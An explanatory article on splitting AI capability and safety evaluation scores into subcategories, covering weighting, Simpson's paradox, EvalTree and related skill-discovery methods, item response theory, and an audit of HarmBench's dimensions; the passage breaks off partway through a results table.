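# How to split capability and safety evaluations into finer categories, and when to stop

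## What a single score hides and what it means to split it

An evaluation of an AI system tests how the system behaves, usually to help somebody decide whether and how to use it. Most evaluations combine many small tests into one number, such as the share of tests the system passed. This number is useful for ranking systems and tracking progress, but it merges results that may have little to do with each other. Evaluators therefore often split it by subject, kind of mistake or kind of harm. They can do this in many ways, which may give quite different pictures of the same system, and the data don't determine how fine the categories should be.

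OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies how coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) speed up the company's research. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the October estimate was 46%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI also sorted tasks by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users. A manager who assumed a 46% chance of success on every task would underestimate the agents at monitoring and overestimate them at writing serving code.

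The 79% and the 25% are not parts of the 46%, because a total and its parts have to come from the same tests. The two figures cover a longer period and sort tasks by type, not length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) blurs this distinction by putting the 46% success rate beside a 75% failure rate on inference code, as if the second figure were part of the first.

### Items, categories and weights

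An item is one question, task or prompt in an evaluation, with its graded result. An aggregate score combines the results of many items into one number, usually their average. Decomposing that score means sorting the items into categories and giving each category its own score, called a subscore. An axis is the property by which the items are sorted, such as subject or difficulty. Categories on the subject axis might include history and chemistry.

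A capability evaluation measures what a system can do. A safety evaluation measures whether the system does or could do harm, either through its own tendencies or through misuse. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, a survey of more than 125 papers, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) point out that the same tasks can serve for both. They also found that people use "capability evaluations" to mean different things: developers and regulators want to know if a system is safe to deploy, while a company thinking of adopting it wants to know if it can do a particular job. Builders of benchmarks (standard sets of items for comparing systems) mostly report averages, whereas safety evaluators often look for the worst case.

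*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 61.2% set out to measure something with several components. "Agentic capabilities", for instance, include recognising what a user wants and producing output in a required format. The reviewers recommend measuring such components separately.

The arithmetic that connects the parts to the whole is simple. Suppose every item belongs to exactly one of m categories. Category i holds nᵢ of the N items, and the model passes cᵢ of them, so its subscore is sᵢ = cᵢ / nᵢ. The aggregate score S is then

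S = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / N = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ, with wᵢ = nᵢ / N.

The weights wᵢ add up to 1, so a plain average over items is already a weighted average over categories. Its weights depend on how many items of each kind the builders happened to collect, and they could have chosen different weights. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which compares training datasets in several languages, averages within each category first and then across categories, so every category counts equally however many tests it contains.

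Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 900 mathematics items and 100 law items. One model passes 90% of the mathematics items and 50% of the law items, and another passes 80% of each. The first model scores higher if every item counts equally (86% to 80%), but lower if the two subjects count equally (70% to 80%). Both averages are correct, but they measure different things, because the first gives mathematics nine times the weight of law.

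The formula fails when an item counts in more than one category. In CALAMITA, a community benchmark for Italian, a single task may test several abilities. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) notes that the category totals therefore do not add up to the whole. The subscores can still be useful, but combining them with the weights above does not give the aggregate.

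Sometimes nobody chooses the weights. On the website LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the votes feed a public ranking. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 of these judgments, from April to July 2025, by the topic of the prompt. About 30% concerned programming and AI. Over 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and visitors still picked a winner 79% of the time. Another 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry". Three of Anthropic's Claude models ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis, but none of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20. Few visitors had sent prompts of that kind, so doing well on them had little effect on a model's overall score.

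### When the total reverses the parts

If the weights differ from one model to the next, the total can contradict every one of its parts. Suppose two models have each worked through 1,000 tasks:

| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 190 of 200 (95%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) |
| Model B | 720 of 800 (90%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

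A is better than B at both routine and hard tasks, but its total is 27 points lower because hard tasks made up 80% of A's work and only 20% of B's. If both models had the same share w of routine tasks, A would lead by 5w + 10(1 − w) points, which is never less than 5. On B's easier mix, A would score 84% against B's 78%. On A's harder mix, B would score 42% against A's 51%. A's harder workload therefore lowers its score by 33 points (from 84% to 51%), which outweighs the 6 points by which it would beat B on B's mix.

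Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described the effect in 1951. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) states it as inequalities: p/q < P/Q and r/s < R/S can both hold while (p + r)/(q + s) > (P + R)/(Q + S). This can happen because pooling two groups gives the larger group more weight, and the larger group can differ between the two sides.

This can happen only if the systems faced different mixes of tasks, which is normal when the results come from real use and people choose what to delegate. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. But the mix of tasks had also changed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Changes in what people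 delegate can have a large effect. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If its users raise the share of monitoring from 20% to 60%, its overall success rate climbs from about 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agent. Sorting tasks by expected length removes some of this effect, but the mix can still change considerably within each length band.

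### Equal totals, different profiles

On a fixed benchmark, every model answers the same items, so each category has the same weight for every model, and a model that leads in every category must also lead overall. The danger is that two models can get nearly the same total with different category scores.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) gives an idea of how common this is. It pooled 54 existing benchmarks, labelled the items by subject, skill and cultural focus, and ran 15 openly available models on about 33,000 of the English items. Among pairs of models with totals within five points of each other, the median gap in the total was 1.24 points. The average absolute gap within categories had a median of 4.70 points across subjects and 5.02 across skills. In 29.5% of all pairs, the model that led in science trailed in art and sports.

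Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) give a starker example in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, with human test-takers. The model scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a test of visual reasoning. The mean of the two, 0.49 above average, describes neither result. They suggest also publishing the spread of the scores around the mean, which here is 1.50. Readers could then see that the results differ widely, though not which one is bad.

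The same thing happens with safety results. *Intra-fairness* researchers study whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute, such as race, makes it more biased about others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found no such spillover when it analyzed all contexts together, but it found significant deterioration for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status once it separated out ambiguous contexts.

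### The main axes

The most obvious ways to split an evaluation are by subject and by skill. A question about why ice floats is science by subject and perhaps reasoning by skill, so the two methods can group the same items differently.

A statistical axis groups test questions by models' results instead of by content. If models that fail puzzles about timetables also tend to fail puzzles about seating plans, more than their general strength would predict, an analyst may infer that a single unobserved quantity, called a latent dimension, affects both. Bean and colleagues mention factor analysis, a standard technique for finding such dimensions, as a possible way to separate an ability from the test's incidental demands.

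Evaluators can also sort failures by what went wrong. In 2025 OpenAI compared its models o3 and o1 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Accuracy was almost the same, at 49% for o3 and 47% for o1, but o3 hallucinated (stated something false as fact) on 51% of the questions and o1 on 44%. That leaves 0% for o3 and 9% for o1, presumably questions the model declined to answer. A user who cannot check the answers has reason to care more about this difference than about two points of accuracy.

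The grade for a single answer can also be split. A rubric does this by listing requirements, called criteria, for a grader to judge one at a time. Jung and colleagues studied LMArena votes, which were cast without a rubric. On mathematics prompts where exactly one of two answers was correct, people voted for the correct one only 74% of the time. Where both were correct, people still named a winner in 56% of cases. Their votes apparently mixed correctness with style, which a rubric would have scored as separate criteria.

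Safety evaluators often divide results by type of harm. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs from its model GPT-5.4 Thinking would comply with its policy on harassment, before counting safeguards outside the model. That leaves about 470 violations per million outputs. The figure covers only harassment and doesn't measure how the model handles other topics, such as questions about weapons.

### Purpose before axis

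Which of these axes are worth using depends on what someone will do with the result. A developer repairing a model needs to know why it failed, since a low chemistry score could come from missing knowledge, bad arithmetic or a misread instruction, and each needs a different fix. A buyer comparing models needs subjects and skills weighted to match their own work. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, the top two models changed places when the researchers replaced a general mix of items with one suited to a legal chatbot. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs a separate result for each type of harm, because a perfect score on harassment does not make up for helping with a weapon. Burden and colleagues call these motives understanding, comparison and assurance.

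How many categories are useful also depends on their purpose. For quick communication, Morris and colleagues favour the ten to twenty broad abilities in a leading theory of human cognition, because fewer might hide important strengths and weaknesses and many more would be unwieldy. Lists of practical skills make more sense to someone choosing a model for a job, but one European catalogue contains about 14,000 skills.

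Evaluators should write down their purpose before choosing how to split a score, because someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find a flattering split. In the LMArena data, the model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, so its makers could truthfully advertise first place while a competitor cited 19th. A useful statement of purpose names the decision the evaluation will inform and the results that would change it.

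Jung and colleagues reasonably object that people cannot fully specify the evaluation they want in advance. They built a tool that lets users adjust the weights and watch the ranking change, and it appeared to help the ten practitioners who tried it look past the global ranking. Exploring like this is a good way for people to find out what they care about, but it becomes a problem when they then report their favourite ranking as if they had planned it all along. Fixing the weights after exploring, and then scoring the models on fresh items, avoids most of this problem.

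Splitting can also go too far and produce differences that are only noise. If 1,000 items are divided evenly among 50 categories, each category has 20 items, and a single lucky answer moves its subscore by five points. Even a model that was equally good at everything would show a best and a worst category. As Jung and colleagues grouped the LMArena prompts into more clusters, the topics became more specific, but it became harder to tell any two models apart within a cluster. They settled on 400 clusters as a compromise. Many evaluators would not notice such noise, since only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

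## Grouping test items by the skill or subject they test

Many benchmarks come with their items already categorized. MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, sorts its items into subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has 57 subjects. Evaluators can use these labels without extra work. The builders also fixed the labels years before today's models existed, so they can't have chosen them to make one of those models look good.

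Fixed categories have a single level of detail, so they are too broad for some uses and too narrow for others. In *EVALTREE*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 75.1% of the MATH items on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. The label "geometry" may be enough for someone choosing a homework helper, but a developer writing new training problems needs to know whether the model does badly on trigonometry or on areas.

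Having a language model write the categories saves people from reading thousands of items, but someone still has to choose how many categories to use. In QualEval, a method from 2024, a model reads the items in batches and lists the abilities they require, then merges the lists until a preset number of abilities remains, such as 20. The model rates how relevant each ability is to each item on a scale from 1 to 5. An optimisation program then assigns every item to two abilities so that total relevance is as high as possible.

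EvalTree, a method by Zeng and colleagues, groups test items into a tree instead. The top node holds all the items, and each level below divides them into narrower groups, so users can read the results at whatever level suits their purpose.

### How EvalTree builds the tree

First, a language model receives each item with a correct solution and writes a phrase describing the skill the item requires. The phrase must not mention the item's particular content, so a problem about trains and a problem about water tanks might both get the label "setting up equations for rates".

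An embedding model then converts each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the program can use the distance between two embeddings to measure how closely the items are related.

The third step groups the points with k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. Someone has to choose k, and EvalTree does this by trying every value from 2 to 10 and keeping the one with the highest silhouette score. For a single item, let a be its average distance to the other items in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

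s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

An item with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6 because it is much closer to its own cluster than to the neighbouring one. An item with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 scores −0.2 because it is closer to the neighbouring cluster. A clustering's score is the average of its items' scores. EvalTree repeats the procedure inside each cluster and stops dividing a group when no value of k gives a positive score.

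Finally, a language model works upwards from the items and writes a description of each node that covers the descriptions of its children.

EvalTree uses the silhouette score to pick the best of nine candidate splits, but the best may still be poor. *JE-IRT* (2025) grouped MMLU questions into 37 to 87 clusters and found low silhouette scores throughout, which suggests that the questions don't fall into sharply separate groups. EvalTree accepts any positive score, so it can keep splitting where there is no natural boundary. It also builds the tree without using the evaluated model's results. The same tree can therefore be used for many models, but an item's position depends only on how a language model described it.

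### How EvalTree picks out weaknesses

The user sets a threshold success rate τ, such as 50%, and EvalTree runs a binomial test at every node. The test gives the probability that a model with a true success rate of τ would pass as few of the node's items as this model did. If that probability is below 5%, EvalTree counts the node as weak.

EvalTree reports a weak node only if all its direct children with at least 20 items are weak too. Otherwise it examines the children. It also examines the children of nodes that are not weak, since a good average can hide a weak subset. It stops descending a branch when it reports a node or reaches one with fewer than five items.

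Here is a small tree with invented results and a threshold of 50%:

| Node | Parent | Passed | Accuracy | Probability | Weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | none | 96 of 180 | 53% | 0.83 | no |
| Geometry | Mathematics | 56 of 80 | 70% | above 0.99 | no |
| Algebra | Mathematics | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0.03 | yes |
| Four operations | Algebra | 26 of 40 | 65% | 0.98 | no |
| Abstract algebra | Algebra | 14 of 60 | 23% | below 0.001 | yes |
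| Groups | Abstract algebra | 4 of 25 | 16% | below 0.001 | yes |
| Rings | Abstract algebra | 5 of 20 | 25% | 0.02 | yes |
| Fields | Abstract algebra | 5 of 15 | 33% | 0.15 | no |

EvalTree does not report algebra, although the model is weak at it overall, because the model passes 65% of the four-operations items. A simpler method would report algebra, and a developer who then ordered more algebra problems would spend part of the budget on arithmetic the model can mostly do. EvalTree next examines abstract algebra. The model is weak at groups and rings. It does not count as weak at fields, but that category has only 15 items, too few to stop EvalTree from reporting abstract algebra. With 15 items, a model counts as weak only if it passes three or fewer, so passing more than three is poor evidence of competence. EvalTree therefore reports "abstract algebra" and goes no further down that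 branch.

The 20-item minimum only partly solves the problem of small groups. Suppose the user lowers the threshold to 40% and the results stay the same. Abstract algebra still tests as weak, with a probability below 0.01. Rings no longer does, even though the model passed only five of its 20 items, because a model with a true success rate of 40% would pass five or fewer about 13% of the time. EvalTree then can't report abstract algebra, because rings is one of its children, and reports only "groups". The condition on children treats a group that the test could not show to be weak as if it were fine, so the level of detail in the report depends partly on how many items each group contains.

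Zeng and colleagues do not correct for running many tests on one tree, and leave users to allow for this when they choose τ.

The number of weaknesses EvalTree reports doesn't measure how weak a model is. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) ran EvalTree on MATH for five small models in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*. It reported 71 weaknesses for Llama 3.1 8B but only 4 for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the five. This is probably because, when a model does badly nearly everywhere, EvalTree flags a few broad nodes near the top of the tree and doesn't search below them.

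### Testing the reported weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with QualEval and with TextDiff, which uses a language model to identify likely weaknesses from 50 items the tested model failed and 50 it passed. The models they used are now old, so their scores only illustrate the method.

In one comparison, the researchers used 4,000 MATH items to find weaknesses, then measured accuracy on held-out items that needed the same skills. Accuracy was consistently lowest on the weaknesses EvalTree identified. TextDiff was sometimes badly wrong. One of the ten weaknesses it reported for Llama 3.1 8B concerned matrices and determinants, where the model scored 60%, well above its overall 48.7%.

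The researchers could not use held-out items to find the weaknesses a method had missed, because nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses. They therefore invented a model with ten known weaknesses. It had a 70% chance of passing an ordinary item, and each weakness that an item involved multiplied this chance by a factor d. With d = 0.2, the model had a 14% chance of passing an item that involved one weakness and about a 3% chance of passing an item that involved two.

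When each method reported ten weaknesses on MATH with d = 0.2, the results were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision here is roughly the share of items under the reported weaknesses that involved a planted weakness. Recall is the share of items with planted weaknesses that the report covered, and F1 combines the two. QualEval covered almost everything because its categories were broad. One planted weakness involved Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree named the formulas, while QualEval reported trouble with "linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations".

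This is good evidence that EvalTree can find weaknesses of the right size. But the test favours any method that groups items by described skill, because the researchers used described skills to define the weaknesses they planted. Real models may fail for reasons that aren't in any description of the item, such as losing track of a long calculation.

The researchers also used the reported weaknesses to generate training data. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 128 new problems aimed at these weaknesses raised its MATH score from 48.7% to 52.4%, about 2.5 times the gain from the same number of general mathematics problems. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, QualEval required about 8 times as much language-model use as EvalTree, and TextDiff about 20 times as much, because their use grows with the number of weaknesses and EvalTree's does not.

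In a later comparison, *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) got less favorable results for EvalTree. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks. They split the items in half, built trees on one half, and checked whether the weak groups came out in the same order of severity on the other. EvalTree's median rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and in one case the order nearly reversed (−0.87). Its weak groups did score below the model's overall average on the new items in 18 of 20 cases. So a developer can have some confidence that a reported weakness is real, but can't assume that the one ranked worst really is.

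TIDE, the alternative that Chen and colleagues propose, uses the models' results to choose the splits. A language model is given only the items and their answers, and it suggests several rules for dividing them. The program keeps the rule that best makes each model's results uniform within groups and sets the models apart from one another. It stops when groups become too small, the tree reaches a maximum depth or no rule brings enough improvement. The resulting groups have readable definitions, unlike dimensions inferred from results alone. The groups' rank correlations ran from 0.70 to 1.00. Many of the correlations for both methods are round numbers typical of rankings of four or five groups, so the individual values are probably noisy, but the overall difference between the methods is large.

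### Reading skills from solutions, critiques and activations

EvalTree gives each item one skill description, but most hard problems take several steps. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write a step-by-step solution to each item and name the skill used in every step, from broad ("visual recognition") to narrow ("treble clef recognition"). Items that share a skill form a "skill-slice". The method needs a strong model to write the solutions, but it doesn't need access to the internals of the models being tested.

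Pooling benchmarks helps because a skill with only a few items in each test may have enough across several tests to form a usable group. The researchers pooled about 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks and got 278 slices with at least 100 items each. Three leading models of 2024 had overall scores within 0.4 points of each other, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

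To check the labels, Moayeri and colleagues mixed them with unrelated skills and asked other models which were relevant. These models accepted 94.1% of the real labels, and people who checked a smaller sample accepted 95.7%. The labels were about as good on items that GPT-4o got wrong, which matters because hard items are the ones worth studying. The researchers also sent each item to whichever of the three models had done best on similar skills elsewhere, and overall accuracy rose by about 3%. This modest gain shows that the differences between slices carry over to new items.

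*SKILLVERSE* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the models' answers. A language model compares two answers and writes a critique, which the method breaks into single judgments, such as that model A failed to identify cities in Eastern Europe. The method embeds only the task part of each judgment, then merges the closest groups step by step until one remains. The user can cut the resulting tree at any height. This approach can isolate a failure within a single answer, such as the wrong tone in a travel plan that has the right number of cities. It needs a reliable judge, but when the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o judge the same 1,000 pairs of answers, their verdicts correlated at only 0.65.

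The clusters matched human judgment fairly well. Pairs of tasks that people considered similar shared a cluster 92% of the time, and dissimilar pairs were in different clusters 88% of the time. These figures exclude every pair that people rated as in between, where it's hard to draw a boundary. A more convincing test used the skill report to predict new weaknesses. GPT-4o read the report on Gemini 1.5 Flash and proposed tasks that Gemini might fail. Gemini succeeded on 55% of them, compared with 77% of the tasks that GPT-4o proposed without any performance data.

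The competency-gaps method of Bohacek and colleagues looks inside the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features out of many thousands. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept, and a language model gives it a label. The score for a concept c on one benchmark is a weighted average of the item results:

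score(c) = Σ mᵢ sᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where mᵢ is the model's result on item i and sᵢ is how strongly that item activates the concept. If three items activate a concept at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model passes only the first, the score is 0.6. Every item can count towards many concepts, in different amounts.

The method requires access to a model's internals and an autoencoder, although an autoencoder trained for another model gave broadly similar themes. On ten benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B did well on concepts related to coding and badly on those related to politely refusing requests. The method can also find gaps in the benchmarks. Of the labelled concepts, 314 did not appear in any of the ten, including some about an assistant explaining its own limitations.

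To validate their method, Bohacek and colleagues compared its results with those of AutoDetect, a tool in which language models write and grade questions in 116 categories. For Llama 3.1 8B, their method flagged 115 of the 116 categories, including 42 of the 43 that AutoDetect had found weak and all 73 others. Flagging every category would have recovered all 43, so recovering 42 is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem. The method also reported more than 8,000 further gaps outside AutoDetect's categories, far more than any developer could act on.

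The scores hardly changed when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the items, so the method is at least stable. But they acknowledge that a concept will still get a low score if it happens to be active mostly on hard items, even when it has nothing to do with the failures.

### When the fault lies in the evaluation

A weak category can also point to a fault in the grading. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to the voting site Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, and ranked 64 models separately at each node. At a node about "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

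The researchers read the prompts and found many toxic requests. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the prompts at this node, compared with 4.7% across the site. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, often because it was a refusal, voters at this node preferred the toxic answer 86.8% of the time. GPT-4 appeared weak here largely because it was willing to refuse, as its developers had intended.

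The percentages at the node could come from as few as 38 votes, so the exact preference is uncertain. Across the whole site, voters chose the toxic answer in 50.9% of such comparisons, which is still a problem for anyone who reads the votes as a measure of quality. Evaluators should therefore read a sample of the items and grades in a weak category before trying to fix the model.

### Where the groups go wrong

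A common failure is to group items by their wording or topic when the purpose was to group them by what they demand. Moayeri and colleagues tried to retrieve items that test a given skill, and skill labels worked far better than embeddings of the questions or images themselves. Two questions about music can require quite different skills, and this may become clear only in the solution. (GPT-4o both wrote the labels and judged the retrieved items, which may have widened the margin.)

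The labelling model may not always need to see a solution. *SkillEval* (2026) had another model compare skill labels written with and without one. In the comparisons where that model chose consistently, it picked the labels written without a solution 50.4% of the time. Solutions seemed to help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but not on MATH.

Language models also word their labels inconsistently. *KCluster* (2025) notes that a model may give slightly different labels to questions an expert would group together. Sometimes one label is just the plural of another. Clustering the embeddings fixes much of this, but the descriptions of the clusters can then be too vague. Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *COMPREHEND*, measured how much of a node's description applied to the items below it. On a sample of real user requests, EvalTree scored 22.6 out of 100 and their own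 method scored 41.7.

The difference arises partly because EvalTree's descriptions are meant to cover everything in the children, while those of Balakrishnan and colleagues include only what the children have in common. The comparison also forced EvalTree to split every group in two, which is not its normal setting. Still, vague labels are a problem. In the test with planted weaknesses, one of EvalTree's findings was "Solving and manipulating algebraic, quadratic, and probability equations", and a developer could not tell from this what to fix.

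Items that need several skills cause a different difficulty. If a model fails a geometry problem because of an arithmetic slip, a tree that lists the problem only under geometry will record a geometry failure. Letting items belong to several groups helps, and also makes the groups larger. When *SkillEval* gave each item a single skill, 43% of its clusters had fewer than 10 items, compared with 36% when it gave each item several.

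But when groups overlap, weakness in one skill can lower scores in several groups. If most items on reading graphs also need arithmetic, a model that is bad at arithmetic will look bad at reading graphs. Moayeri and colleagues addressed this by turning single solution steps into short questions. For example, a step that identified two musical notes could become a question asking which notes were shown. They put each question to a model five times, and the models gave inconsistent answers more often on skills where their slices had low accuracy (a correlation of −0.675). A low slice score together with inconsistent answers is much better evidence of a weak skill than the slice score alone. *CRAFT* (2026) instead clusters pairs of a prompt and one grading criterion, so a single answer can succeed in one group and fail in another.

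The tree may also depend on the embedding model, which determines the distances used to group items, though two studies of related systems found that changing it had little effect. *Atlas* (2026) used clusters to decide which model should handle a request, and accuracy stayed between 63.1% and 63.9% across five embedding models. *RAILS* (2026) used a language model to help cluster texts. Changing the embedding model hardly affected how well the clusters matched the correct ones, while changing the language model had a much larger effect.

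Neither result settles the question for a tree of skills, because many items can move between groups without changing an average much. Other choices in building the tree can matter. When Zeng and colleagues replaced their recursive k-means with a method that merges groups from the bottom up, the training data guided by the new tree did about as well on MATH but worse on a coding benchmark, where accuracy was 33.4% instead of 36.9%. A sensible precaution is to build the tree twice, with different embedding and labelling models, and to act first on the weaknesses that appear both times.

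## Finding separate dimensions in patterns of passes and failures

A tree of skills groups items by what a language model wrote about them, so two items can share a branch even if the AI models that pass one usually fail the other. An analyst can avoid this by starting from a table of results, with a row for each AI model, a column for each item and a pass or failure in each cell. The analyst then works out how many separate abilities are needed to reproduce the pattern. The standard tool is item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians (researchers who measure mental abilities) developed for human exams.

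### One ability

IRT gives each AI model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, on the same scale. Each item also has a discrimination, a. The probability that the model passes the item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. Discrimination sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. If the discrimination, a, is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time and a model one unit below passes 27% of the time. If a is 3, they pass 95% and 5% of the time. An item with a discrimination near zero is useless for comparing models, because weak and strong ones pass it about equally often. A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by looking for the values that make the observed table most probable.

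Statisticians call this version the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, because it has two parameters per item. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. The 3PL adds a minimum chance of passing to each item, so even a very weak AI model sometimes passes, as a guesser does on a multiple-choice test.

The Rasch model adds little if the only aim is to rank models that answered the same items. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that Rasch ability estimates rank models in the same order as their average scores. The 2PL can change the order. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail different items. Suppose three items have discriminations of 2, 1 and 1. A model that passes only the first two gets a higher ability estimate than one that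 passes only the last two, because the 2PL in effect weights each pass by the item's discrimination.

Item response theory is useful for splitting scores because it separates how hard an item is from which ability it tests. If models pass 90% of one group of items and 50% of another, the groups may test different abilities, or one may just be harder. If all the items test a single ability and have positive discrimination, the model with more of that ability is more likely to pass each item, however hard it is. So if model A reliably beats model B at declining to print song lyrics, and B reliably beats A at declining to write malware, no set of difficulties can explain both results, and the analyst needs to include a second ability in the analysis.

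### Several abilities

The multidimensional version gives each AI model d abilities and each item a discrimination and a difficulty for each of them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂) + … + a_d(θ_d − b_d).

A word problem might need both reading and arithmetic, with both discriminations at 1 and both difficulties at 0. A model with abilities of 2 in reading and −1 in arithmetic then has z = 1 and passes 73% of the time, as does a model with 0.5 in each. *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, a tutorial, calls this kind of statistical model compensatory, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. That isn't always realistic, since reading carefully can't make up for being unable to multiply.

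In an exploratory fit, the analyst chooses only the number of dimensions, and every item may depend on all of them. The model then estimates the dimensions from the data. Rotating the axes doesn't change any prediction, so someone has to choose an orientation and then decide what each axis means.

In a confirmatory fit, the analyst assigns each item to a dimension beforehand, and the item gets a non-zero discrimination only on that dimension. The dimensions therefore have names from the start. The fit also estimates how strongly the abilities correlate. If two abilities correlate at nearly 1, they rank the AI models in nearly the same order, so there's little point in reporting both. A confirmatory fit that predicts well supports the analyst's grouping, but another grouping might predict just as well.

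### Deciding whether an extra dimension helps

A statistical model with more dimensions can always fit the results it was built on at least as well, because the extra dimensions can also fit noise. Analysts therefore hide some of the results, fit the model to the rest and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. Evaluators can also use held-out prediction more generally to decide when to stop splitting categories.

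Log-loss measures how good the predictions are. Each hidden result's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the fit assigned to the actual outcome. The log-loss is the average of these scores, and lower is better. A probability of 90% for the actual outcome gives a score of 0.11, 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30, so log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

AIC and BIC, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, don't hide any results. They start from how well the fit matches the data and add a charge for every number it had to estimate:

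AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of estimated parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the probability that the fit gives to the observed data. Lower values are again better. BIC charges more than AIC whenever n is 8 or more, so it tends to choose simpler descriptions.

### The audit of HarmBench

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run from Stanford, combines five datasets into one safety score. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether any part of that score measures a single attribute, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the datasets might plausibly do so, but three of those were too easy to be useful for telling models apart, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. That left HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful output, which had a pass rate of 67%.

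The researchers had results for 81 AI models. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer passed only if both gave it a perfect score. The researchers dropped two items, leaving 398, which HarmBench's builders had already grouped in two ways. The first grouping, by response type, has 199 standard items (direct harmful requests), 99 contextual items (requests set in a longer scenario) and 100 copyright items (requests to reproduce protected text). The second, by harm domain, has seven groups, such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. Copyright is a category in both groupings, with the same 100 items.

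For each statistical model, Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the results, fitted the rest from twenty random starting points and kept the fit that best matched the visible results. They did this for five different random splits. The table gives averages:

| Statistical model | Dimensions | Parameters | Held-out log-loss | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability, Rasch | 1 | 479 | 0.330 | 17,158 | 21,066 |
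| One ability, 2PL | 1 | 877 | 0.470 | 25,806 | 32,961 |
| One ability, 3PL | 1 | 1,275 | 0.322 | 17,600 | 28,001 |
| Exploratory, 2PL | 3 | 2,631 | 0.284 | 17,782 | 39,245 |
| Response types, Rasch | 3 | 641 | 0.263 | 13,881 | 19,110 |
| Response types, 2PL | 3 | 1,039 | 0.258 | 13,707 | 22,183 |
| Harm domains, 2PL | 7 | 1,363 | 0.255 | 13,961 | 25,080 |

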